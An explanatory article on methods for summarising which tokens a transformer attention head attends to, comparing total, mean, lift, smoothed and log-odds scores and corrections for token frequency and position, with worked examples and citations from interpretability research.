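# Summarising what attention heads attend to with word clouds and token rankings

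## What an attention head does and why it needs a summary

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. At each position in a text, the head gives a weight to every word it can draw on and gathers information from those words in proportion to their weights. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and each produces a new table of weights for every text, so there are far too many to read. Researchers therefore condense one head's weights over many texts into a ranked list of the words that receive the most attention, or into a word cloud, a picture of words in which font size represents a score.

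### Tokens, layers and heads

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each of which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. In Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, "interpretability" becomes "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 becomes "1" and "776", according to Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, show that spaces also affect the split. The name Ralph is a single token after a space but becomes "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some entries in a list of the tokens a head attends to most will therefore look odd to a reader who expects dictionary words.

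The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each position is called the "residual stream". A typical layer has a set of attention heads that work in parallel and a feedforward network that processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

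GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. OpenAI released the model in 2019, and researchers still use it as a test case.

### From vectors to attention weights

At every position, a head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream, using three matrices learned in training. The query vector represents the token as the one attending, the key vector represents it as a candidate to receive attention, and the value vector holds the information it will pass on. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 64 numbers.

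To work out how much token *i* attends to token *j*, the head takes the dot product of *i*'s query vector and *j*'s key vector: it multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. It then divides by the square root of the vectors' length *d*, which is 8 when *d* is 64. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights, written α, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials:

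$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights of one query token sum to 1. Each weight is therefore a share of that total, so if one key token's weight rises, the combined weight of the others must fall, even when nothing about them has changed.

The sum in the formula stops at *i* because GPT-2 is a causal model, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. BERT, a 2018 Google model that features in much of the early work on attention, has no such restriction, so its sum runs over the whole text.

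With the weights in hand, the head adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

$$r_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

One more matrix converts *r* into the head's output, which goes into the residual stream at position *i*. Attention weights therefore looked promising to study. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, argued that a weight has a clear meaning as the amount one word counts in computing the next representation of another.

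### A worked example

If each word in the text "Ann fed her cat" is one token, the attention matrix of a head in a causal model might look like this (the numbers are invented). Each row belongs to a query token, which attends, and each column to a key token, which receives the attention.

| Query token | Ann | fed | her | cat | Row sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 1.00 | – | – | – | 1.00 |
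| fed | 0.70 | 0.30 | – | – | 1.00 |
| her | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | – | 1.00 |
| cat | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Column sum | 2.70 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.00 |

The second row shows how the softmax produces weights. If the scaled scores of "Ann" and "fed" are 0.85 and 0, their exponentials are 2.34 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 3.34, gives 0.70 and 0.30. For the last row, the head adds the value vectors of all four tokens, weighted 0.20 for "Ann", 0.60 for "fed", 0.15 for "her" and 0.05 for "cat" itself.

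The rows show that "fed" and "her" attend most to "Ann", and "cat" attends most to "fed". "Ann" attends only to itself because it has no other token to attend to.

The columns behave differently. Each query token has exactly 1 to give out, while nothing fixes how much a key token takes in. "Ann" collects 2.70 and "cat" only 0.05. Part of that gap comes from position alone, since all four tokens can attend to "Ann" and only "cat" can attend to "cat". Anyone who wants to know which tokens a head favours has to add up columns, and so inherits this head start for early tokens. (In trained models the first token often draws a great deal of attention whatever it says.)

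This head might connect verbs and pronouns to the person they concern, or it might mostly attend to whatever comes first in the text. Both guesses fit "fed" and "her" equally well, so we can't tell from this one matrix which is right.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

The matrix also leaves out half of the head, so two heads could have identical attention matrices on every text and still do different things. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that which tokens a head takes information from is entirely separable from what information it takes. The query and key matrices together form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from a key token and what it writes at the query token's position. In the example, 0.60 of the mixture at "cat" comes from "fed", but the weight doesn't show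 whether the head passes on the word's identity, the fact that it is a verb, or its tense.

Elhage and colleagues often saw a flaw in very small transformers that illustrates the division between the QK and OV circuits. Suppose a head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". The OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in each case, because once the attention weights are set, the head's effect on the output depends only on the token attended to. The head must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

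Attention weights come from the QK circuit, so a summary of them describes where a head attends. Showing what the head copies requires separate evidence.

Two kinds of head are common enough to have standard names. In a previous-token head, each query token attends mainly to the token before it. An induction head attends from a token to the one that followed an earlier occurrence of the same token, and raises the probability that the same token will follow again. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head attends from the second "cat" to "sat" and makes "sat" more likely as the next token.

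Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, test for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. They also describe how a head in an earlier layer copies information about each token's predecessor into that token's position, so the position of "sat" carries the information that "cat" came just before. The induction head can then match the current "cat" to that information. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the QK circuit of an induction head as pairing a query token X with a key token preceded by X, and its OV circuit as turning the presence of a token into a prediction of that token.

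### Pictures of one text

The oldest way to look at attention is a heatmap, which draws the attention matrix as a grid with darker or brighter cells for larger weights. Researchers were drawing these grids by 2015, before the transformer existed. Transformers made attention harder to inspect because they have so many heads. In 2017 Llion Jones built a viewer that overlaid the patterns of several heads, and in 2019 Jesse Vig of the Palo Alto Research Center extended it into the open-source tool BertViz.

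*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents a main display that lists a text's tokens in two columns, query tokens on the left and key tokens on the right, with lines between them. A thicker line means a larger weight, and colour identifies the head. A second view shows all layers and heads as a page of thumbnails, and a third breaks down a chosen token's weights into the individual numbers of its query and key vectors.

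Some heads are easy to recognise this way. In a previous-token head, the lines all slope to the word before. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) shows one, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. The displays can also suggest what to investigate. Vig gave GPT-2 sentences about a doctor and a nurse and found a head in which "She" attended strongly to "nurse" while "He" attended more to "doctor", a hint that the model links pronouns to jobs through gender stereotypes.

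But a heatmap or line diagram shows only one text, so an analyst has to go through other inputs one by one to check whether a pattern holds in general. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) observed in *AttentionViz* that this is true even of tools built for comparing heads and layers. Elhage and colleagues gave the same warning about their own diagrams of the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, and then tested their induction heads on random repeated tokens.

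Luger and colleagues re-examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had identified by its role in answering multiple-choice questions. In a broad sample of data, none of the texts on which the head was most active was a multiple-choice question. They came to think that the head helps the model repeat earlier content more generally, by picking out what the text is about to mention. A researcher who had looked only at quizzes would have labelled the head much too narrowly.

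### What a token summary should deliver

Looking at more texts produces too many weights to read. Vig and Belinkov ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, averaging about 28 tokens each. That gives 1.44 million attention matrices and well over half a billion weights, from short texts and a model that is tiny by present standards. The size of a matrix grows with the square of the text's length, and a single head produces 500,500 weights on one text of 1,000 tokens.

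A token summary deliberately discards the individual texts and the order of the words. It keeps one number for each token in the vocabulary, called a token score, which summarises how much attention the head gives that token across many texts. Sorting the tokens by score produces a token ranking, and drawing them with font sizes that match their scores produces a word cloud. Query tokens, which are the tokens that do the attending, can be summarised the same way. HeadVis, a tool built by Luger and colleagues, lists a head's top query tokens and top key tokens by average attention. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced more than 36,000 public pages of this kind, one per head. For one head in Claude Haiku 3.5, both lists were mostly place names, with some people and sports teams.

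A reader can take in lists like these in a few seconds and compare them with another head's. The lists should reflect ordinary text in general, so that one striking example cannot mislead, and they should be specific enough to suggest what the head responds to. Attention weights alone cannot confirm a hypothesis such as "this head has something to do with places." Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount experiments in which researchers changed attention patterns drastically and the model's predictions stayed the same. To confirm the hypothesis, a researcher has to intervene, for example by ablation, which means removing or replacing a head's output and measuring what changes. A model may have 144 heads or many thousands, and a good token summary helps the researcher decide which to test first, and for what.

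## Computing a score for each token

The calculation of a token score uses only attention weights and has six steps.

1. Choose a corpus, meaning a collection of texts for the model to read.
2. Run the model on each text.
3. Record the attention matrix that the chosen head produces on each text.
4. Label every column with the vocabulary entry of its key token, and group the columns that share a label, whichever texts they come from.
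5. Reduce each group to one number.
6. Sort the tokens by that number.

Step 4 groups columns by vocabulary entry, which discards context. If "Ann" occurs 30 times in the corpus, all 30 columns go into one group, regardless of the surrounding text. "Ann" after a space and "Ann" at the start of a paragraph are different vocabulary entries, so they form separate groups unless the researcher merges them.

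A program can add each attention matrix to a running total for every vocabulary token and then discard the matrix. In Luger and colleagues' specification for HeadVis, an offline program scans the corpus and then derives the top tokens without running the model again. It stores only the largest weights in each row, or those above a threshold, because full matrices make the files too big. A total computed from trimmed matrices would miss attention that a token receives in many small amounts.

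Step 5 leaves the most room for choice, and the choice can turn a ranking upside down.

### Five ways to reduce a group of columns

Write *x* for a text, *x<sub>j</sub>* for the token at position *j*, and *n<sub>t</sub>* for the number of times vocabulary token *t* occurs in the corpus. The total attention received adds up every weight in the group:

$$\text{Total}(t) = \sum_{x}\;\sum_{j:\,x_j=t}\;\sum_{i\ge j}\alpha_{ij}(x)$$

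The mean per occurrence divides that total by the number of occurrences:

$$\text{Mean}(t) = \frac{\text{Total}(t)}{n_t}$$

It can exceed 1, because one key token can collect attention from many query tokens. (A different mean divides by the number of weights in the columns, and it never exceeds 1. Anyone comparing "mean attention" across two tools should check which denominator each one uses.)

The maximum weight is the largest single weight that any occurrence of the token receives:

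$$\text{Max}(t) = \max_{x,\;j:\,x_j=t,\;i\ge j}\alpha_{ij}(x)$$

The top-choice count is the number of query tokens that give their largest weight to an occurrence of *t*:

$$\text{Top}(t) = \sum_{x}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\!\left[x_{j^*}=t\right],\qquad j^*=\arg\max_{j}\alpha_{ij}(x)$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. *Logion* (2023), a project that applies machine learning to Greek philology, uses the same rule to decide which token a given token "attends most to".

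The remaining score takes account of how many tokens compete for attention. In a causal model, the row for position *i* contains *i* weights that sum to 1, so their average is 1/*i*. Dividing a weight by this average gives a multiple:

$$\text{Multiple}_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1/i} = i\,\alpha_{ij}$$

An attention weight of 0.2 is 0.8 times the average in a row of 4 tokens, but 20 times the average in a row of 100. A token's score can then be its largest multiple of the row average.

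The formulas give these results for the "Ann fed her cat" matrix from the previous section. Each token occurs once, so its mean per occurrence equals its total.

| Key token | Total | Maximum weight | Top-choice count | Largest multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 2.70 | 1.00 | 3 | 2.4 |
| fed | 1.05 | 0.60 | 1 | 2.4 |
| her | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.6 |
| cat | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 |

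"Ann" has the highest total, maximum and top-choice count, but part of that lead is uninformative. Its maximum of 1.00 comes from the first row, where "Ann" can attend only to itself. Every text begins with such a row, so any token that ever opens a text gets a maximum of 1.00. The HeadVis specification avoids this by leaving the first row and the first column out of its maxima. The multiple also avoids it, because a weight of 1.00 in a row of one token is exactly average and scores only 1. On that measure "fed" ties with "Ann", because 0.60 in a row of four and 0.80 in a row of three both come to 2.4.

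The maximum depends on a single weight, and a common token has more chances to produce an extreme one. The top-choice count doesn't reflect how far the top weight exceeds the others, and even a weight of 0.1 can be the top choice if the rest of the row is spread thinly enough.

### How the total and the mean can disagree

If a corpus has 1,000 tokens and every row sums to 1, the head distributes 1,000 units of attention. These invented figures show where 56 of those units go.

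| Token | Occurrences | Total attention | Mean per occurrence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Paris | 4 | 12 | 3.0 |
| a rare name | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |

Ranking the tokens by total attention puts "the" first, "Paris" second and the rare name third. Ranking them by mean attention reverses the order, even though the head is the same.

With 1,000 units shared among 1,000 tokens, the average occurrence receives exactly 1 unit. An occurrence of "the" receives less than half of that, so the total puts at the top of the list a word that the head tends to pass over. "The" wins only because there is so much of it. (Lift, which the next section explains, compares a token's share of the attention with its share of the text.)

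The mean has the opposite problem, ranking the rare name first because of one occurrence in one text. Its 4 units of attention must have come from at least four query tokens, since none can give more than 1, but all of those tokens were in the same passage. The head may have attended to the name itself, or to a position that attracts attention whatever the word. "Paris" looks like the most promising of the three because its mean is high across four occurrences, though that is still very few.

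A researcher forming a hypothesis about a head usually wants the mean rather than the total, because the mean measures how strongly a token attracts attention when it is present, not how much of the head's attention it receives overall. The researcher usually also wants some protection against high scores that arise by chance.

### Ranking query tokens, and pairs

The same procedure, applied to rows, shows which tokens do the attending, but it needs a different reduction because the attention weights in each row sum to 1. A query token's mean is therefore always 1, and its total is its number of occurrences, so ranking by total attention given would produce a word-frequency list.

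Vig and Belinkov measured how much of a head's attention came from each part of speech. They excluded attention to the first token of each sentence, so the remaining weights in a row could sum to less than 1. In the early layers of GPT-2, heads gave that token little attention, so rows still summed to nearly 1, and each part of speech had a share close to its frequency in the corpus. Differences between heads appeared only in later layers.

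A query ranking can instead use the largest weight in each row, which is high for tokens that concentrate their attention on one token. HeadVis colours each token by this number in its view of individual texts.

It is also possible to keep query and key together. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, take each query token of type *s* and add up its attention to all key tokens of type *t*:

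$$A_{st} = \sum_{i:\,T(x_i)=t} p_q(x_i)$$

Here *p<sub>q</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the attention weight on position *i*, and *T* gives the vocabulary entry of the token at that position. Averaging over a corpus produces a table of how much attention one token typically gives to another, such as "her" to "Ann". The table shows which tokens attend to which, and two separate lists would lose that information. But it is too large to read at a glance, because GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens makes 2.5 billion possible pairs.

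Adler and colleagues also tested how well averages over token types can reproduce what attention heads do. In Pythia, a family of open models, they replaced every attention head with its average behaviour. Early in training, this left prediction error on real text unchanged at three model sizes, up to 12 billion parameters. Around when induction appeared, the original and averaged models began to diverge, and the gap then widened. Token-level averages therefore describe heads better early in training than at the end.

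### Scores in use

HeadVis is the clearest current example of token scoring for single heads. It lists a head's top query and key tokens by mean attention. These lists are a starting point. Luger and colleagues had to write test sentences and analyse the QK circuit to learn more about the head whose lists were mostly place names.

AttentionData, a small hackathon tool, scores each token by a single head's attention to it, expressed as a multiple of the row average. Its demonstration runs GPT-2 small on 100 web texts and ranks the results for head 7 in layer 10. The top ten entries are "in", "measure", "by", "now", "their", "children", "B", "on", "week" and "3", all with a score of 29.0.

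That tie probably comes from the formula. No weight can exceed 1, so no multiple can exceed the number of tokens in its row. A weight of 1 in a row of 29 tokens gives a multiple of exactly 29, so the ten tied weights were most likely at or very near 1 in rows of that length. The score cannot separate them. It would also rank a weight of 0.1 in a row of 500 tokens above all ten, because its multiple would be 50.

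The demonstration's list ranks individual weights without combining a token's occurrences, so it is closer to a maximum than to a mean. Among the weights for "their" alone, the top one has a multiple of 29.0, the next 13.6 and the tenth 6.3. One extreme case put "their" in the top ten, and I would not read a theme into that word or the other nine.

Top-choice counts are older than most work on transformer heads. In *Leveraging prior knowledge for protein–protein interaction extraction with memory network*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a model to find pairs of interacting proteins in biomedical abstracts. They counted how often each word received the maximum weight in its sequence across the test set, and published the top 20. The list includes "phosphorylation", "mutant", "bind" and "kinase", words that biologists often use to describe mutations and interactions. The model was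 a memory network, an earlier design without transformer heads, so the list describes the attention of a whole model trained for one task.

In *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao and Wang (2021) studied BART, a model in which one part reads an article and another writes a summary of it. For each word of the summary, they found the article word to which each head gave the most weight, then counted, head by head, what kinds of word these were. In the top layers, they tended to be words that the model was about to copy. In the bottom layers, they were more often important words that the model was not about to write, and on one set of news articles they were frequently the first word of the document.

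In *Classifying Scientific Publications with BERT*, Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez (2021) trained BERT and two scientific variants, SciBERT and BioBERT, to sort papers into 22 fields. For each paper's title and abstract, they averaged the attention matrices of all 12 heads in the last layer and kept the words whose mean attention was above the average for the matrix. They then listed the words they kept most often in each field. BERT's lists include "species", "gene" and "protein" for biology, and "history" and "archaeological" for history and archaeology. Commas and other punctuation also appear, and BioBERT's lists contain many words like "of" and "in".

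Counting how often a word passes a test favours common words, as a total does. After removing words like "of", Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez compared the attended words with the words that occur in the most documents and found an overlap of up to 64%.

### What pooling heads does to a list

A pooled list can look more sensible than a single head's list and still be useless for interpreting heads. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, show how far pooling can remove differences between models. They averaged the attention each position receives and summed the results over all of a model's heads, for 67 models and 850 documents. They weighted attention by the size of the vector the head writes, but found similar agreement between models without that weighting.

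After the average effect of position was removed, the rank correlation between a model's profile of a document and the consensus of the other models was 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation with the consensus for a different document was 0.02. The models came from different laboratories and had different tokenizers and designs, so the pooled profile mostly reflects the text.

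Maiorca and colleagues worked with positions in documents, whereas a token ranking groups positions by vocabulary entry. Summing across heads removes differences between them, and grouping positions afterwards cannot restore those differences. Pooling heads is reasonable for finding which words in a set of papers attract attention, but finding out what head 7 does requires scoring it by itself.

### Word pieces, rare tokens and the corpus

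Lists of word pieces are hard to read, so researchers often merge the pieces into words before scoring. *Logion* sums the attention that goes to a word's pieces and averages the attention that comes from them. If a query token gives 0.3 to "interpret" and 0.1 to "ability", the whole word receives 0.4, and the row still sums to 1. Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez averaged the pieces' weights instead. Averaging the attention received would give the word 0.2 and would lower the scores of long technical words relative to words that the tokenizer leaves whole.

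Some heads attend between the pieces of a single word, and merging those pieces turns the pattern into a word attending to itself. It is therefore safer to score the raw tokens first and merge them for display.

Rare tokens call for a minimum count. In the invented corpus above, requiring two occurrences removes the rare name and puts "Paris" first by mean. Requiring five removes "Paris" too and leaves "the" in front. With so little text, the threshold practically writes the list. In a corpus a thousand times larger with the same word frequencies, "Paris" would occur 4,000 times and easily pass either threshold. (Smoothing, another subject of the next section, reduces the scores of rare tokens without a sharp cut-off.)

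Some evidence suggests that the score should still take frequency into account. Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez took the 100 highest-scoring words for each field and counted how many were linked to that field in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. With BERT's mean attention as the score, the count was 169 across all fields. Weighting the words by how often they occurred, which moves the score towards a total, raised the count to 296. Part of the gain may arise because ConceptNet has more links for common words, and the scores pooled attention across heads. Even so, ranking by mean alone evidently selected many words too obscure to be informative.

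A list can include only tokens that occur in the corpus, since other tokens get no score. Lin and Chanin generated all their public HeadVis data from a version of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, without its copyrighted parts. Vig and Belinkov used Wikipedia, and cautioned that its uniform encyclopedic style might not represent dialogue or song lyrics. The format of the text also affects the scores. Clark and colleagues gave BERT pairs of paragraphs with special markers at the start and between them, as in its training, and many heads put more than half of their attention on those markers and on punctuation. A corpus prepared without the markers would produce quite different lists.

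Text length affects the scores too. The first token of a 1,000-token text can receive up to 1,000 units of attention, while the first token of a 28-token sentence can receive at most 28. Mixing long and short texts therefore gives extra weight to tokens that occur early in the long ones. Cutting all texts to the same length makes the scores easier to compare.

A simple check on all these choices is to compute the list on separate portions of the corpus and see how much it changes. Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez did this with their sets of attended words. On average, 87% of the words that appeared in either of two SciBERT sets appeared in both.

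### Scoring classes of tokens

When individual tokens are too rare to score reliably, a researcher can group them into classes. The procedure stays the same except that the label on each column is now a class, such as "noun". Vig and Belinkov computed the share of a head's attention that goes to each part of speech:

$$P(\text{tag}) = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}(x)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{pos}(x_j)=\text{tag}]}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

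The numerator is the total attention received by tokens with the tag, and the denominator is all the attention in the analysis. A separate program tagged the words. When GPT-2's tokenizer split a word, each piece got the word's tag.

Head 0 in layer 9 gave 43% of its attention to nouns, compared with an average of 21% across all heads. Comparing heads avoids the problem with "the", because nouns are equally common in the text for every head. For 13 of the 16 tags, at least one head gave more than double the average share. The five heads that attended most to proper nouns were all in the last three layers, and the five that attended most to determiners (words like "the" and "this") were all in the first four.

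Classes can also describe position. *exBERT* (2019) presents a tool that searches a corpus for matches to a chosen token and summarises a head's attention by part of speech and by distance. For one head and the token "of", all 50 matches showed attention to the next word. A token ranking for that head would mostly list words that often follow others in the corpus, while the summary by distance shows that the head attends to the next word.

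Tokens can also be grouped by frequency. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) ranks the tokens of each paragraph by how common they are in the corpus and adds up each head's attention at every rank. For one head in layer 1, attention and frequency had a correlation of −0.97. The head attended to distinctive words such as "Subscribe" and "Washington", while most other heads in the layer attended more to punctuation and common words. These weights came from a single query position, the first token the model generated after a 50-token opening, so the head may behave differently elsewhere in a text.

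Scores for classes are steadier than scores for individual tokens because each class pools many more occurrences, but they can only show distinctions that the researcher thought to include. Grouping tokens by part of speech would make a head that attends to place names look like a head for proper nouns, and only the individual tokens would show that the nouns were places.

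## Correcting for token frequency and position

In the invented corpus from the previous section, total attention ranked "the" first even though the head tends to give it little attention. The problem is worse in real corpora, where token frequencies differ far more. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) plots how often each entry in GPT-2's vocabulary occurs in 9 billion tokens of web text, and the counts range from zero to the order of 100 million. If one token is 1,000 times as common as another, the rarer one needs 1,000 times the mean attention to match it in total attention. Few heads have preferences that strong, so a ranking by total attention tends to list the most common words in the corpus, whichever head it describes.

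### Lift

Lift divides a token's share of the head's attention by its share of the text:

$$\text{Lift}(t) = \frac{\text{Total}(t)/A}{n_t/N}$$

Here *A* is the total attention in the analysis, *N* is the number of tokens in the corpus and *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number of occurrences of *t*. A lift of 1 means the token gets exactly the attention expected from its frequency.

If every row sums to 1 and the researcher excludes nothing, each of the *N* query tokens contributes one unit of attention, so *A* equals *N*. The two cancel, and the lift becomes Total(*t*)/*n<sub>t</sub>*, the mean attention per occurrence. In the invented corpus of 1,000 tokens, "the" makes up 10% of the text and receives 4% of the attention, so its lift is 0.4. "Paris" has a lift of 3, and the rare name, which occurs once, has a lift of 4.

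A token's mean attention and its lift differ when the researcher excludes some of the attention. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the first token of each text, and the researcher excludes that share. The remaining tokens then receive about 0.4 units each on average, so a token with a mean of 0.4 has a lift of 1. Both measures rank the tokens in the same order, because lift divides every mean by the same constant. Lift is easier to compare between heads because a lift of 1 is always average.

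The measure comes from text analysis. Sievert and Shirley (2014), in *LDAvis*, credit it to Taddy (2011), who used it to rank words in topic models. These models sort a collection's vocabulary into themes. Sievert and Shirley found the measure noisy, because very rare words that occur in only one topic can rank high. The one-off name ranks high for the same reason.

### Smoothing

A single occurrence is weak evidence for a lift of 4. Smoothing allows for this by adding *k* imaginary occurrences to every token, each with the average attention of 1:

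$$\text{Smoothed}(t) = \frac{\text{Total}(t)+k}{n_t+k}$$

With *k* = 5, "the" scores 45/105, or 0.43, "Paris" scores 17/9, or 1.89, and the name scores 9/6, or 1.5. "Paris" now ranks first. The name's score falls the most because the five imaginary occurrences outweigh its one real occurrence. The score for "the" hardly changes.

The number 5 is arbitrary, but any *k* above 0.8 would put "Paris" first here. A very large *k* causes a different problem, which is easier to see with the formula in another form:

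$$\text{Smoothed}(t) = 1 + \frac{\text{Total}(t)-n_t}{n_t+k}$$

As *k* grows, the denominators become nearly equal, and the ranking approaches a ranking by excess attention, Total(*t*) − *n<sub>t</sub>*. A common token that receives slightly more attention than expected can then outrank an uncommon token that receives several times the expected amount.

Smoothing matters less with more data. In a corpus 1,000 times larger, with 4,000 occurrences of "Paris", adding five imaginary ones would lower its lift only from 3 to 2.998. But the formula doesn't account for how many texts the occurrences come from. A name that occurs 20 times in one article counts as much as a name that occurs once in each of 20 articles, even though the first may reflect a peculiarity of that article. The number of texts is therefore worth recording beside each score.

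### Log-odds with a prior

The political scientists Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) ran into similar problems in *Fightin’ Words* when they listed the words that distinguished Democratic from Republican speeches on abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. Subtracting one party's word proportions from the other's filled the lists with words like "to", "and" and "the". Taking the ratio of each word's odds instead put obscure word stems such as "bankruptci" and "Chines" at the top.

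"Fightin' Words" also rejects two popular fixes. A stop list, which deletes common grammatical words, would remove "her", a word with obvious political content in a debate on abortion. It would also promote "Senate", which ranks high only because it is frequent. A minimum count does not solve the basic problem, because the words that barely pass it then take the top ranks.

Monroe and colleagues instead divided each log-odds ratio by an estimate of its uncertainty. Adapted to attention, with the head's attention as one group and the text itself as the other, the calculation is:

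$$\delta_t = \log\frac{a_t+\alpha_t}{A+\alpha_0-a_t-\alpha_t} - \log\frac{n_t+\alpha_t}{N+\alpha_0-n_t-\alpha_t}$$

$$z_t \approx \frac{\delta_t}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{a_t+\alpha_t}+\dfrac{1}{n_t+\alpha_t}}}$$

In these formulas, *a<sub>t</sub>* is the token's total attention, α<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of imaginary observations of the token (the prior), and α<sub>0</sub> is the sum of α<sub>*t*</sub> over the vocabulary. With no prior, the log-odds ratios are −0.98 for "the", 1.11 for "Paris" and 1.39 for the name, so the name still ranks first. Dividing each ratio by its uncertainty gives −5.2, 1.9 and 1.2, so "Paris" then ranks first.

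The prior can also reflect known word frequencies. Monroe and colleagues made each word's imaginary count proportional to its frequency in Senate speeches on all topics. Common words then needed much stronger evidence to stand out. "The", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped out of the Republican top 20, and stems including "infant", "brutal" and "brain" replaced them.

For attention, these *z*-scores are useful for ranking tokens but not for judging statistical significance. The formula assumes independent counts, but the name's 4 units all come from query tokens in one passage, so the calculation overstates the evidence.

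Another version of the prior sets most differences to exactly zero. When Monroe and colleagues applied it to speeches congratulating sports teams, where they expected no partisan divide, only a handful of words had nonzero partisan scores, and those were small. This would be useful for attention heads because a ranking always has a top ten, even for a head with no preference among tokens.

Comparing a head with the model's other heads, instead of with the text, shows what sets it apart from them. Vig and Belinkov made a similar comparison between one head's attention to nouns and the average. If the other heads give "the" 20 units of attention on average, a head that gives it 40 is giving twice the usual amount, even though a lift of 0.4 means that "the" gets less attention than its share of the text would predict.

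### Inverse document frequency

Search engines have long used a simpler correction. Inverse document frequency gives each word a weight of log(1/*d*), where *d* is the fraction of documents that contain it. A word that occurs in every document gets a weight of zero.

A researcher can apply this to attention by multiplying each token's total by its weight. Suppose the 1,000-token corpus consists of 20 texts of 50 tokens, with "the" in all of them, "Paris" in three and the name in one. The weights are 0, 1.90 and 3.00, and the scores are 0, 22.8 and 12.0. "Paris" ranks first because the logarithm grows slowly, so the name's higher weight isn't enough to offset its lower total attention.

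But the weight depends only on the texts, so it is the same for every head. "The" would score zero even for a head that attended only to "the", and some early heads in GPT-2 do attend heavily to determiners. Lift would reveal such a head. The method also needs many documents. When Monroe and colleagues used only two, treating each party's speeches as one document, it selected words that one party used and the other never did.

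*attn_viz.py*, a script for inspecting the summarisation model PEGASUS, computes the weights from attention instead of word counts. It passes the attention from every step of generating a summary to a function that returns one inverse-document-frequency weight for each position in the article. If the analogy with documents holds, positions that attract attention at nearly every step get low weights, however common or rare the words there are.

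### An adjustable compromise

Sievert and Shirley proposed a score called relevance that lets the reader choose how far to correct for frequency. For attention, let φ<sub>*t*</sub> be the token's share of the head's attention and *p<sub>t</sub>* its share of the text:

$$r(t) = \lambda\log\varphi_t + (1-\lambda)\log\frac{\varphi_t}{p_t}$$

Setting λ to 1 ranks tokens by total attention, and setting it to 0 ranks them by lift. In the three-token example, "Paris" ranks first for any λ between about 0.21 and 0.63. The name ranks first below that range, and "the" ranks first above it.

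Sievert and Shirley's examples come from a topic model of online newsgroup posts, in which one topic came mostly from a motorcycle group. With λ at 1, that topic's top five terms were "out", "up" and placeholders for email addresses and numbers. With λ at one third, they were "oil", "plastic", "pipes", "fluid" and "lights".

They then tested the score on 29 colleagues, who saw five terms for each of 50 topics and chose the matching newsgroup from three options. For topics of medium difficulty, the estimated success rate peaked at 70% with λ around 0.6. It was about 63% with λ near 1 (no correction) and 53% with λ near 0 (lift alone), so ranking by lift alone was worse than not correcting at all. The best value may well differ for attention heads, but the result is a good reason not to show readers a list ranked by unsmoothed lift.

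### The advantage of early tokens

Frequency corrections treat all occurrences of a token alike, but in a causal model an early occurrence can receive more attention than a late one. Consider a head with no preferences, which spreads each query token's attention evenly. The row for position *i* then contains *i* weights of 1/*i*. In a text of *n* tokens, the token at position *j* receives:

$$E_j = \frac{1}{j}+\frac{1}{j+1}+\cdots+\frac{1}{n}$$

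If each token divides one unit of attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, the first token in a four-token text receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or 2.08 units. The others receive 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. Early tokens receive more because more query tokens can attend to them and because early query tokens divide their attention among fewer tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first receives 7.49 units, the 500th receives 0.69 and the last receives 0.001.

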